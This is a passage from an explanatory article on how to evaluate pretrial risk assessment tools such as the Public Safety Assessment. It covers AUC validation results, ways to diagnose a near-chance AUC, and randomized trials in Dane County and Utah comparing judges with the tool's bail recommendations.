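Selection mattered more for the accuracy of the predictions. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same researchers fitted a regression to only the released New York defendants, as is usual, then refitted it with estimates extrapolated to all defendants. The correction reduced the average squared error by about 12.5%.

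Their figures also cast some doubt on imputation. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those failed. The usual regression, which fills in outcomes from 12 recorded facts, implies that about 39% of the detained would have failed, while the extrapolated rates imply about 63%. If the higher figure is even roughly right, the judges knew a good deal that those 12 facts did not capture. That is a reason to prefer Kleinberg and colleagues' worst-case figures to their headline ones, though it doesn't directly contradict their results, because they used more detailed records and predicted only missed court dates.

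The 63% has its own weakness because no judge released everyone. Some released 85% of defendants or more, but the estimate assumes the line keeps its shape up to 100% release. The line could bend if lenient judges differ from strict ones in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable, 59%, wrongly blames only 5% of the careful ones, while the judge who finds the fewest liable, 51%, wrongly blames 45%. If bail judges varied like this, part of the slope between strict and lenient judges would reflect their skill, and extending the line to 100% release could give the wrong failure rate.

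## Working out what an AUC near 0.5 means

Pretrial scores usually beat chance by a clear margin, even when researchers test them only on released people. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of six tools, including the PSA, in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, which is the source of the 0.64 to 0.73 range that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore unusual. The tool may be useless, but a coding mistake, a badly recorded outcome or a very cautious cutoff can produce the same number.

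### What PSA validations usually find

*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) tested the PSA on felony defendants released in New Mexico's largest county. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested it in two of the state's other judicial districts. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) covered both felonies and misdemeanors. *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023) applied the tool to old cases from Fulton County, Georgia, where courts were not yet using it. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) studied people released on recognizance.

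| Place | Cases | AUC, missed court | AUC, new arrest | AUC, new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County | 22,387 | 0.664 | 0.636 | 0.571 (flag) |
| Two other New Mexico districts | 10,872 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 (flag) |
| McLean County | 6,345 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 (flag) |
| Fulton County | 20,209 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 (six-level scale) |
| Pennington County | 4,570 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Not tested |

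The 2025 New Mexico report gives the Bernalillo results as 0.58 to 0.69, but the overall figures in the 2024 study run from 0.571 to 0.668. For the 2025 figures, Severson and colleagues write that they kept only released defendants, yet they list only 83.4% of the sample as released before trial. If the others were in jail, the analysis counted them as successes, which would lower the AUC if they had high scores.

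Pennington County's AUC of 0.55 for missed court dates is unusually low. Zottola and colleagues list twelve earlier PSA validations, and none of them received the lowest grade for any outcome.

### Where the grades come from

Those grades are "poor" for an AUC below 0.55, "fair" from 0.55 to 0.63, "good" from 0.64 to 0.70 and "excellent" at 0.71 or above. Severson and Ferguson take them from Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh's 2013 guide to risk tools used in American corrections. Desmarais also led the 2021 review and worked on the Pennington study.

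The boundaries correspond to small, medium and large effects in behavioral research, which by convention are gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations between the averages of two groups. If the scores of people who fail and people who don't form bell curves of equal width, those gaps give AUCs of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71.

That makes the grades lenient for a decision about jail. An effect can be large by the standards of psychology and still leave a court with many errors. A tool with an AUC of 0.71, the lowest graded "excellent", ranks the wrong person higher in 29% of pairs, counting ties as half. The same grade covers every AUC from 0.71 up to 1, which is perfect prediction.

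Researchers don't apply the grades consistently either. The 2024 New Mexico study calls the range up to 0.63 "fair", while the 2025 study cites the same guide and calls it "poor". For a yes-or-no output, AUC and balanced accuracy are the same quantity, yet Greiner and colleagues called the violence flag's AUC of 0.61 weak evidence that the flag works and its balanced accuracy of 0.605 moderate evidence.

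### The violence flag as a real yes-or-no output

The PSA's violence flag has been tested in several places, so it is a good guide to what a two-valued output can achieve. The flag comes from a six-level scale based on age, the current charge, pending charges and past convictions. In Bernalillo County, people at levels 5 and 6 get the flag.

| Place | Share flagged | Violent arrest rate, flagged | Violent arrest rate, not flagged | AUC |
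|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County | 16.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.571 |
| Two other New Mexico districts | 12.8% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 0.584 |
| McLean County | about 15% | 13% | 4% | 0.61 |

The McLean share is an estimate from the published failure rates. Flagged people were two to three times as likely as others to have a new violent arrest, so the flag helps predict these arrests in all three places. But roughly nine in ten flagged people had no such arrest.

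Severson and Ferguson give two reasons why the flag does worse than the PSA's other scores. The first is that turning a scale into a yes or no discards information. Their data support this. Before that conversion, the violence scale had an AUC of 0.623, and the flag kept only a little over half of the excess above 0.5. Their second reason, that violent arrests are rare, is weaker, because a rare outcome makes the AUC less precise but doesn't lower it.

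The flag's AUC also varied by race in Bernalillo County. It was 0.626 for Native American defendants, 0.585 for white defendants, 0.556 for Hispanic defendants and 0.530 for Black defendants. The 99% interval for Black defendants, 0.471 to 0.589, was the only one that included 0.5. That group had 1,690 cases and only about 108 new violent arrests, so the estimate is imprecise. The full scale, before the cutoff is applied, had a higher AUC for Black defendants, 0.578, with an interval from 0.509 to 0.647. The underlying factors therefore predict violent arrests among Black defendants, but the cutoff discards much of that information.

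Two intervals can overlap even when the groups differ significantly, so the overlap doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the groups did not differ significantly. The gap between Black and Native American defendants is 0.096, about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 comparisons. Allowing for the six possible pairs of groups weakens the evidence, but it is still too strong to dismiss.

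In McLean County, the flag's balanced accuracy differed by at most 0.019 between Black and white defendants, but this may be a local result. The 2025 New Mexico study could not test whether accuracy differed by race because 64.6% of its cases had no record of race. Differences by sex were small and inconsistent. The flag's AUC was 0.588 for men and 0.557 for women in the 2025 study, but 0.568 for men and 0.570 for women in Bernalillo County.

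### Check the coding

Anyone who gets an AUC near 0.5 should check the coding first, since this takes minutes. Swapping "detain" and "release" throughout a dataset turns an AUC of 0.65 into 0.35 but only turns 0.48 into 0.52, so a complete reversal cannot explain a result near 0.5.

Reversing the coding of only some cases can produce an AUC near 0.5. Suppose an analyst combines cases from both versions of Virginia's Praxis and mistakes a "yes" in the older table, which meant release, for a flag. If the true TPR is 40% and the true FPR is 20% in both versions, the old cases will show a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 80%. With equal numbers of old and new cases and the same failure rate in each group, the combined TPR and FPR are both 50%, and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

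An evaluator can check whether the flag is coded backwards by comparing the average risk scores of flagged and unflagged people, separately for each period and data source. Flagged people should nearly always have the higher average. The outcome needs the same check, because some agencies record failures and others record successes. The 2025 New Mexico study, for example, reports court appearance rates.

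### Calculate the highest area the flag could reach

A tool that flags very few people will have an area near 0.5 even if it chooses them well. Let s be the share of released people it flags, b the base rate and v the positive predictive value. The TPR is then s × v ÷ b, and the FPR is s × (1 − v) ÷ (1 − b). Putting these into the formula for the single-point area gives:

Area = ½ + s × (v − b) ÷ [2 × b × (1 − b)]

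The area is highest when v is as high as it can be. If the tool flags no more people than will fail, v can reach 1. If it flags more, the best it can do is include everyone who fails, which makes v equal to b ÷ s. The ceiling is therefore:

- ½ + s ÷ (2 × b), when s is no larger than b
- ½ + (1 − s) ÷ [2 × (1 − b)], when s is larger than b

Data from Fulton County show how much this can matter. DeMichele and colleagues report the numbers of people and new violent arrests at each level of the violence scale, so we can work out how well a flag would have performed at each cutoff. The base rate was 7.4%, and the full scale had an AUC of 0.65.

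| Levels flagged | Share flagged | Violent arrest rate, flagged | Area | Highest possible area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 2.0% | 21.6% | 0.520 | 0.633 |
| 4 and up | 9.1% | 18.0% | 0.570 | 0.991 |
| 3 and up | 22.9% | 13.9% | 0.608 | 0.917 |
| 2 and up | 52.7% | 10.3% | 0.611 | 0.756 |

With Bernalillo County's cutoff, the flag would have an AUC of 0.520, which is rated poor on the usual scale. Yet 21.6% of the people it flagged had a new violent arrest, compared with 7.1% of everyone else. The AUC is low because the flag covers only 399 of 20,209 people and so misses 94% of those who had a violent arrest. A court looking for a small group at much higher risk might find this the most useful of the four cutoffs.

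If the failure rates of flagged and unflagged people are far apart and the ceiling on the AUC is low, the cutoff is the problem. In Bernalillo County the ceiling was about 0.94, so a shortage of flagged people does not explain the flag's AUC of 0.571.

### Check the interval

For a yes-or-no output, the standard error of the area is simpler than for a full curve. With F people who failed and S who did not:

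SE = ½ × √[TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ F + FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ S]

Applied to the Bernalillo flag, this gives a 99% interval of 0.55 to 0.59, which matches the published one.

A flag with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 15% has an AUC of 0.575. In a sample of 1,000 people with 50 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.64. With only 20 failures, it runs from about 0.47 to 0.68, which includes 0.5, so a flag that beats chance could easily appear not to.

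Published AUCs are also more extreme in small samples. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of sentencing tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

### Check the outcome and how staff recorded it

A tool may predict one outcome well and another poorly, so the next step is to test the same output against each outcome separately. In Bernalillo County, the PSA's overall category, which combines its scores for missed court dates and new arrests, had an AUC of 0.668 for missed court dates but 0.587 for arrest for a violent crime. The PSA's violence scale, which was built to predict that second outcome, had an AUC of 0.623.

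An outcome may not measure what its name suggests. In Pennington County, the AUC for missing court was 0.48 for Native American people, and those with the lowest score missed court more often (about 57%) than those with the highest (40%). The scores are unlikely to have been reversed, because the same scores worked normally for white people.

The way staff recorded failures is a more likely one. They entered only the first failure in each case, and the system did not let them enter both a missed court date and a new arrest. Someone whom police arrested before a hearing therefore counts as having appeared in court. This affects a great many cases, since 1,700 had a missed court date and 1,697 had a new arrest. Because no case could have both, only 26% had neither. (The report's summary puts successful cases at about two-thirds, which is roughly the share without a missed court date or the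 share without an arrest, taken separately.)

People with high scores for missed court also tend to have high scores for new arrest, because the two scales share several factors. They are therefore more likely to have an arrest that hides a later missed hearing. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the two scores are related as they are in Bernalillo County, and that the arrest rate depends only on the new-arrest score. About 49% of Native American people with the highest missed-court score would then have been arrested first, compared with 21% of those with the lowest. Among those not arrested first, about 78% of the highest scorers and 72% of the lowest scorers missed court.

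The backward trend disappears under those assumptions, so the AUC of 0.48 is poor evidence that the score fails for Native American people. That doesn't prove the score works for them, but Pennington County could find out whether it does by recording every missed hearing and every arrest, with dates.

### Separate the charge from the score

If the score predicts failure but the recommendation does not, the charge may be responsible. An evaluator can check this by sorting flagged people by the reason for the flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, the Praxis flagged 30 people because they were at level 6 and 114 because of their charge. If the 30 failed at level 6's usual rate of 37% and the 114 at only 9%, together they would fail at about 15%, the same rate as everyone else, and the recommendation's AUC would be about 0.5. Separating the two groups would show that the people flagged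 for their score were high-risk and those added by the charge rule were mostly low-risk.

A charge can also help predict an outcome of the same kind. In Bernalillo County, a current violent charge and past violent convictions each had a correlation of only 0.058 with a new violent arrest. A charge-based rule that seems not to predict pretrial failures overall should therefore be tested separately against new violent arrests before it is judged uninformative.

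### Split up groups with different failure rates

Combining groups can also hide a tool's predictive power. Imagine two counties, each with two courthouses and 1,000 released defendants. Both counties have exactly the same overall results. The tool flagged 250 people, of whom 50 failed, and did not flag 750, of whom 150 failed. Both rates are 20%, so the TPR and FPR are both 25% and the area is 0.5. Splitting the results by courthouse gives this table:

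| | County A, flagged | County A, not flagged | County B, flagged | County B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courthouse 1 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Courthouse 2 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 135 of 450 (30%) |
| Both | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |

In County A, the flag does not help predict failure at either courthouse. In County B, flagged people fail twice as often as others at both courthouses, and the AUCs are 0.59 and 0.56. County B's combined AUC does not show this because most of the flagged people are at courthouse 1, where few people fail, and most of the failures are at courthouse 2, where the tool flags few people.

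Court practice can create such differences even when the defendants don't change. In March 2022, New Mexico's Supreme Court required extra status hearings for people out of custody, which gave them more chances to miss one. In Bernalillo County, the share who missed court was 19.7% before the pandemic, 29.7% during it and 33.5% afterwards, and Severson and Ferguson think the new hearings were probably the main reason. An analyst who combines those years should also report each period separately.

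Pooling can also raise an AUC if the group that fails more often gets higher scores. In the 2025 New Mexico study, the missed-court score had an AUC of 0.704 in one district and 0.700 in the other, but 0.713 when the two were combined. The combined figure is higher than either because it also reflects how well the score distinguishes one district from the other.

The same thing happened in Pennington County. Native American people had higher missed-court scores than white people and higher recorded failure rates. Using the published rates at each score, we can split the pairs of people compared in the AUC into same-race and different-race pairs. The AUC is about 0.51 for same-race pairs and 0.60 for different-race pairs. The county's overall AUC of 0.55 therefore overstates how well the score ranked people of the same race. It also doesn't show that the AUC for white people was 0.64.

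### When no other explanation is left

If the tool has no predictive power, failure rates for the outcome it was built to predict should be about the same at every score, in every large group. The sample should also be large enough to show a difference if there were one. The results for missed court among women in Pennington County come close to this pattern. At every score, between 58% and 67% of the women appeared, with no steady trend, and the AUC was 0.52. But the same recording rule applied to them, so a faulty outcome measure could also explain the result.

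Detention and supervision can also reduce the differences in failure rates between risk scores, and Greiner and colleagues warn that a good tool may look worse than it is when judges act on it. An AUC near 0.5 among released people is therefore the strongest evidence of a weak tool when the court was not using the tool to make its decisions, as in Fulton County.

### Failing to reject 0.5, and testing for equivalence

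For the women in Pennington County, the test against 0.5 gave a p-value of 0.243, so a score with no predictive value would produce an AUC at least this far from 0.5 in about 24% of samples. This is not the probability that the score is useless. Nor does the result show that the true AUC is 0.5, because with a small enough sample the test will fail to reject 0.5 for almost any tool.

An equivalence test asks for positive evidence that the result is close to chance. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a margin, which is the largest departure from 0.5 that would make no practical difference. The test then has to reject both the possibility that the true AUC is above the margin and the possibility that it is below. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. The table applies a margin of 0.05 on either side of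 0.5 to three results:

| Result | AUC | 90% interval | Differs from 0.5? | Within 0.05 of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-court score, women, Pennington County | 0.52 | 0.49 to 0.54 | Not shown | Yes |
| Violence flag, Black defendants, Bernalillo County | 0.53 | 0.49 to 0.57 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Violence levels 5 and 6, Fulton County | 0.52 | 0.515 to 0.525 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test does not distinguish the first two results, but they support different conclusions. The Pennington score ranked women about as well as chance on the outcome that staff recorded. For Black defendants in Bernalillo County, the flag could be nearly worthless or about as good as it is for everyone else, and finding out which would require more data. The Pennington result also depends on the choice of margin, since it would not pass with a margin of 0.03 instead of 0.05.

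The AUC is the wrong scale for this equivalence test when a tool flags few people. In Fulton, the flag is statistically better than chance and also "equivalent" to it, even though the people it flags are three times as likely as others to be arrested for a violent offense. Virginia's AUC of 0.496 would also pass the equivalence test, because the tool flagged so few of the released defendants.

For such a flag, the analyst should set the margin on the failure rates instead, for example by requiring the flagged group's rate to be within a fifth of everyone else's. The Fulton flag would clearly fail that equivalence test. The Virginia recommendation would also fail, but because 36 flagged people are too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

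## Comparing the recommendation with judges and simple rules

Chance is a low bar for a tool that advises judges, because judges may also beat chance. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others has one TPR and one FPR, so we can plot the judge and the recommendation as two points on the same graph.

Arnold and colleagues' New York estimates allow the algorithm to be compared with judges. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges detained about 176 of the 392 who would fail if released (a TPR of 45%) and 104 of the 608 who would not (an FPR of 17%), almost the same as the algorithm's 44% and 16%. If the extrapolation behind both pairs of rates is right, the algorithm was well above chance but no better than the judges it would have advised. It could still have helped them if it caught people they missed.

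### Which rules to compare

For the table below, we again use the invented group of 1,000 people and assume we know which 200 would fail if released. The figures for the cutoff and the judge are also invented.

| Rule | People flagged | TPR | FPR | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Random flagging | 240 | 24% | 24% | 344 |
| The recommendation | 240 | 40% | 20% | 280 |
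| A plain cutoff on the score | 240 | 45% | 18.8% | 260 |
| The judge alone | 198 | 35% | 16% | 258 |
| The judge with the tool | 204 | 36% | 16.5% | 260 |

The recommendation beats random flagging but does worse than the plain cutoff, which is a harder test. The cutoff catches 10 more failures with the same number of flags, so it also wrongly flags 10 fewer people. A court with these results should ask what it gains from the charge rules that distinguish the recommendation from the cutoff. Neither the recommendation nor the judge is clearly better, since the recommendation catches 10 more failures than the judge but wrongly flags 32 more people.

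Releasing everyone produces the fewest wrong decisions, for the same reason that predicting no failures gives the highest accuracy. This matters for the main trial analysis below, which counts errors this way.

Only the last two rows show whether the tool helps. In this example the judge hardly responds to the tool, so good advice changes almost nothing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool that does well on one of these questions may still do poorly on the next.

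### The Dane County trial

Nobody can observe how a judge would have decided the same case without the tool, so the last comparison calls for an experiment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported early results from a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. They believe it was the first randomized trial of how a risk tool affects real judges' decisions.

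A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to calculate them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense about the person's job and family.

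Enrollment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses cover only the first 12 months, about 40% of the cases, with a year of follow-up. They include 1,891 people and count only each person's first arrest in the period. The judge saw the PSA for 948 of them but not for the other 943.

The decision was between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return with no payment. Some people given cash bail paid it and went home, so "flagged" here means recommended for cash bail, not detention. As Ben-Michael and colleagues describe in their earlier study of safer rules, the recommendation was cash bail if the missed-court or new-arrest score was 5 or more. It was also cash bail for anyone with the violence flag, certain serious violent charges or an extradition. This rule is much closer to a plain cutoff than Virginia's Praxis is.

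| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But the judge's agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. The judge required cash bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it didn't, and the two changes canceled out in the total.

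The researchers also found hints that the PSA affected women and men differently. With the PSA, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, while the share of men fell from 73.6% to 71.8%. The change for women is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

### How randomization gets around the unseen outcomes

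Choices about who got cash bail could still be better even if the totals were similar. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using a slightly updated version of the data. They count two kinds of wrong decision: a signature bond for someone who then fails, and cash bail for someone who would not have failed on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed in any single case, because the person did not get a signature bond.

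Randomization makes the two groups alike on average, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is the same in both. Each of these people got either a signature bond, and we saw the good outcome, or cash bail, and we did not. If showing the PSA lowers the visible share by one percentage point, it must have raised the hidden share by one point. In symbols:

FP(shown) − FP(not shown) = TN(not shown) − TN(shown)

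FP is the share of all cases that ended in needless cash bail, and TN is the share that ended in a signature bond and no failure. We can't see either FP, but we can see both TNs, and the difference between them is all we need. The counts in the 2020 paper are enough to do this by hand:

| Outcome | Signature bond, then failed (not shown → shown) | Signature bond, no failure (not shown → shown) | Change in error rate |
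|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 23.1% → 23.3% | 51.6% → 51.1% | +0.8 points |
| New arrest | 22.4% → 21.3% | 52.4% → 53.1% | −1.7 points |
| New violent arrest | 3.8% → 4.6% | 70.9% → 69.7% | +2.0 points |

The 95% margins of error are about 7 points either way for the first two outcomes and 5 for violent arrests, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant change either. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

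In a commentary on this work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that the calculation needs only two familiar numbers, the release rate and the share of all cases in which the court released someone who then failed. When both kinds of error count equally, the change in the error rate is twice the change in that share minus the change in the release rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method compares judges on the same two numbers.

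The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This is doubtful in Dane County because the PSA also recommended monitoring conditions, which the analysis leaves out. If the judge monitored people more closely after seeing the PSA, a signature bond did not mean the same thing in both groups. The outcome data also changed between the papers. The share of people who missed court is 29% in the 2020 paper and 18% in the later one, so the first row of the table is the least reliable.

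Even with perfect data, the trial could show only which way the judge's operating point moved. Calculating the TPR and FPR requires knowing how many people would have failed on a signature bond, and the trial can only put bounds on that number.

### The tool alone against the judge

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, but staff calculated its recommendation for every case. We can therefore compare the tool with the judge in the cases where they disagreed. When they agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison.

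In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcomes are known. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible outcomes for these 89 people, and use the half of the trial in which the judge saw the PSA to narrow the range.

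For violent arrests, the tool would have made more errors than the judge even in the best case. In the 2020 data, only 36 people who got a signature bond without the PSA had a new violent arrest. If all 36 were among the 195, the tool would still have been wrong about the other 159, which is 123 more errors than the judge made in that group. If the tool was also right about all 89 people in the other group, it would still have made 34 more errors than the judge overall, a difference equal to 3.6% of all cases.

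Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found that the tool had a significantly higher error rate on violent arrests. They also found that following its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail for all three outcomes, although the evidence was weaker for white defendants and for women.

These results reflect how strict the tool was more than how well it ranks people. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Violent arrests are so rare that even a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would almost certainly have made fewer errors than the judge. A fairer test would raise the tool's cutoff until it flagged 25% of cases, which is possible because the method works for any rule that researchers can apply to past cases. The researchers tested one other stand-alone decision-maker, Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024.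 It received the PSA's inputs and was also harsher than the judge.

The researchers did vary the weight on each kind of error. For violent arrests, they preferred the judge if one needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as one missed failure. For missed court dates the figure was 1.63, which means the result was unclear when the two errors counted equally. (The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the tool as significantly worse on missed court dates.)

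No weight from 0.01 to 100 favored the tool, but the study's design made such a result hard to get. Even if only missed failures mattered, which should favor a strict tool, the tool would be certain to come out ahead only if more than 89 of the other 195 people (46%) failed, because all 89 people with unknown outcomes might have failed. Including the other half of the trial lowers that threshold somewhat.

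The researchers also looked for the best rule for deciding when to show judges the PSA. For new arrests, the best rule was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This lowered the estimated error rate by about one percentage point.

### The Utah trial

The same research group ran a larger trial in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests from it in *Triage Score*. The researchers randomized by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first decision without a hearing, using a file that contained the charges, the officer's sworn account and, for half of the defendants, the PSA. They could also search criminal records online.

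Judges in Utah were far stricter than the tool, unlike the judge in Dane County, who was more lenient than it. Without the PSA, the Utah judges released 18.3% of defendants on recognizance, although the tool recommended it for about 66%. With the PSA, they released 23.6%. The increase of 5.3 points has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Per 1,000 cases, the calculation used for Dane County gives about 45 more releases on recognizance without a new arrest in the next two years when the PSA was shown, and about 8 more with one. If a needless cash bail and a release followed by a new arrest count equally as errors, showing the PSA lowered the error rate by about 3.6 percentage points (interval roughly 2 to 5). If such a release counts more than about five times as much as a needless cash bail, showing the PSA did more harm than good.

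But the judges may not have become better at distinguishing people who would be arrested again from those who would not. About 16% of the extra people they released had a new arrest, with a margin of error from 4% to 28%. Among people who got cash bail when the judge had no PSA, the rate was 17%. Some people in the cash bail group spent time in jail, where they could not be arrested, so the group's true risk was probably higher. Even so, releasing a few more people at random might have improved the error rate nearly as much, because the judges were so strict that almost any increase in releases would have reduced their errors.

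For this reason, a trial of the advice does not measure the tool's AUC. Worthless advice could improve decisions by making harsh judges more lenient, and an excellent score could change nothing if judges ignored it. The AUC has to be calculated separately. Among the 924 people whom Utah judges released on recognizance without seeing the PSA, 17.4% of those the tool would have flagged had a new arrest, compared with 9.8% of the others. This gives the recommendation a single-point AUC of about 0.57, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.62. That is modestly better than chance, and it does not include any effect of the PSA on judges' decisions.

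### Whom would the decision change?

Every measure so far asks what a person would do if released. Imai and colleagues argue that a court also needs to know what the same person would do under the alternative. They divide defendants into four groups:

- Safe: no new arrest under either decision
- Preventable: a new arrest only if released without cash bail
- Backlash: a new arrest only if the court requires cash bail
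- Hopeless: a new arrest either way

A risk score puts the preventable and hopeless groups together, because both would be arrested if released. A "triage score" would instead estimate a defendant's chance of belonging to each of the four groups. The court would then choose the decision with the best expected result, given how heavily it weighs the harms of cash bail and new crime.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 5% and leave the second's at 30%. If we count the harm of an arrest as 1 and the harm of cash bail as 0.1, cash bail is better for the first defendant, with an expected harm of 0.15 compared with 0.30 for release. Release is better for the second, with an expected harm of 0.30 compared with 0.40 for cash bail. Even an accurate risk score would be the same for both defendants.

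The proposal also allows for regret, an extra loss counted when cash bail is imposed on someone who would have been fine without it. Nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so the researchers can't group people by how they would behave under each. Instead, they require the losses for the two outcomes to add together, which lets them estimate a policy's average result without those groups.

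The researchers also have to assume that they know everything about a defendant that influenced both the judge's decision and the later outcome. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because there was no hearing and the researchers had the files. They used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into data. The assumption could still fail if a judge found something in an online search that isn't in the researchers' records.

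Under these assumptions, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the penalties assigned in the analysis. A larger penalty for cash bail generally favored showing judges the PSA, consistent with the simple count above. Adding some regret widened the range of penalties that favored showing it, but the effect weakened as regret increased.

The Utah analysis reduced the judges' options to release or cash bail. The researchers acknowledge that, with only two options, ordinary costs without regret can represent the same preferences. Regret would add something new only with more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail, so the useful addition in this analysis is the outcome under cash bail. The researchers also did not build a triage score for courts to use.

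### Judges who override the advice

If judges know things that a tool doesn't, their overrides should improve on its recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail decisions in one US city, using data from October 2016 onward. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

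Judges appear to have done better in Utah. Among people whom the tool flagged and whose judges saw the PSA, 15.9% of those released on recognizance had a new arrest, compared with 23.9% of those who got cash bail. Among people whom the tool would have released, the rates were 11.8% for those released and 14.8% for those who got cash bail anyway. Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce, so Utah judges probably did better than they would have by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

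That is an easier standard than beating the algorithm. A judge could meet it just by noticing which flagged people had the longest records, and the PSA's scores already reflect a person's record. Utah judges also required cash bail for 72% of the people the tool would have released. About 85% of that group had no new arrest, though some were in jail for part of the time.

### Why the studies disagree

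Showing judges the PSA left the overall use of cash bail unchanged in Dane County but reduced it in Utah. The setting seems to explain the difference, because judges' agreement with the recommendation rose by similar amounts, 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and about 6 in Utah. In Utah, most of the disagreements were cases in which the tool recommended release and the judge did not, so more agreement meant more releases. In Dane County, judges departed from the recommendation in both directions, so more agreement meant release in some cases and cash bail in others.

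Evidence from a natural experiment fits this explanation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. She found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges who follow a lenient recommendation face less blame if the defendant fails. If so, a recommendation can change a judge's decision without adding any information about the defendant.

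Studies also disagree about whether judges or algorithms do better. The Dane County judge did better than the tool, but Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could improve greatly on New York's judges. The choice of outcome explains little of this disagreement, because the Dane County tool produced more needless cash bail than the judge whichever outcome the researchers used.

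The difference in method probably explains more. Kleinberg and colleagues held either the number of people in jail or the number of failures constant, so their algorithm could not score better or worse just by being stricter. The Dane County comparison held nothing constant. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues looked at misconduct among released defendants, a measure that leaves out needless detention and so does not penalize a strict rule for it.

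The studies also differed in their algorithms and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm with machine learning on detailed records, whereas the PSA adds up nine factors. The Dane County trial had a single judge, who may have been unusually good. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a court can't learn from a trial with one judge what to expect from the other nine.

Judges would not necessarily get better results by following the recommendations more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Soon after the vote, the judges went back to following the advice at their usual rate.

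## Deciding whether the accuracy is good enough for bail

A tool can predict better than chance, and even better than the judge, and still not be accurate enough to justify jailing someone. To decide whether it is, a court needs to know how many people it would jail for each failure it prevents, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Turning error rates into people

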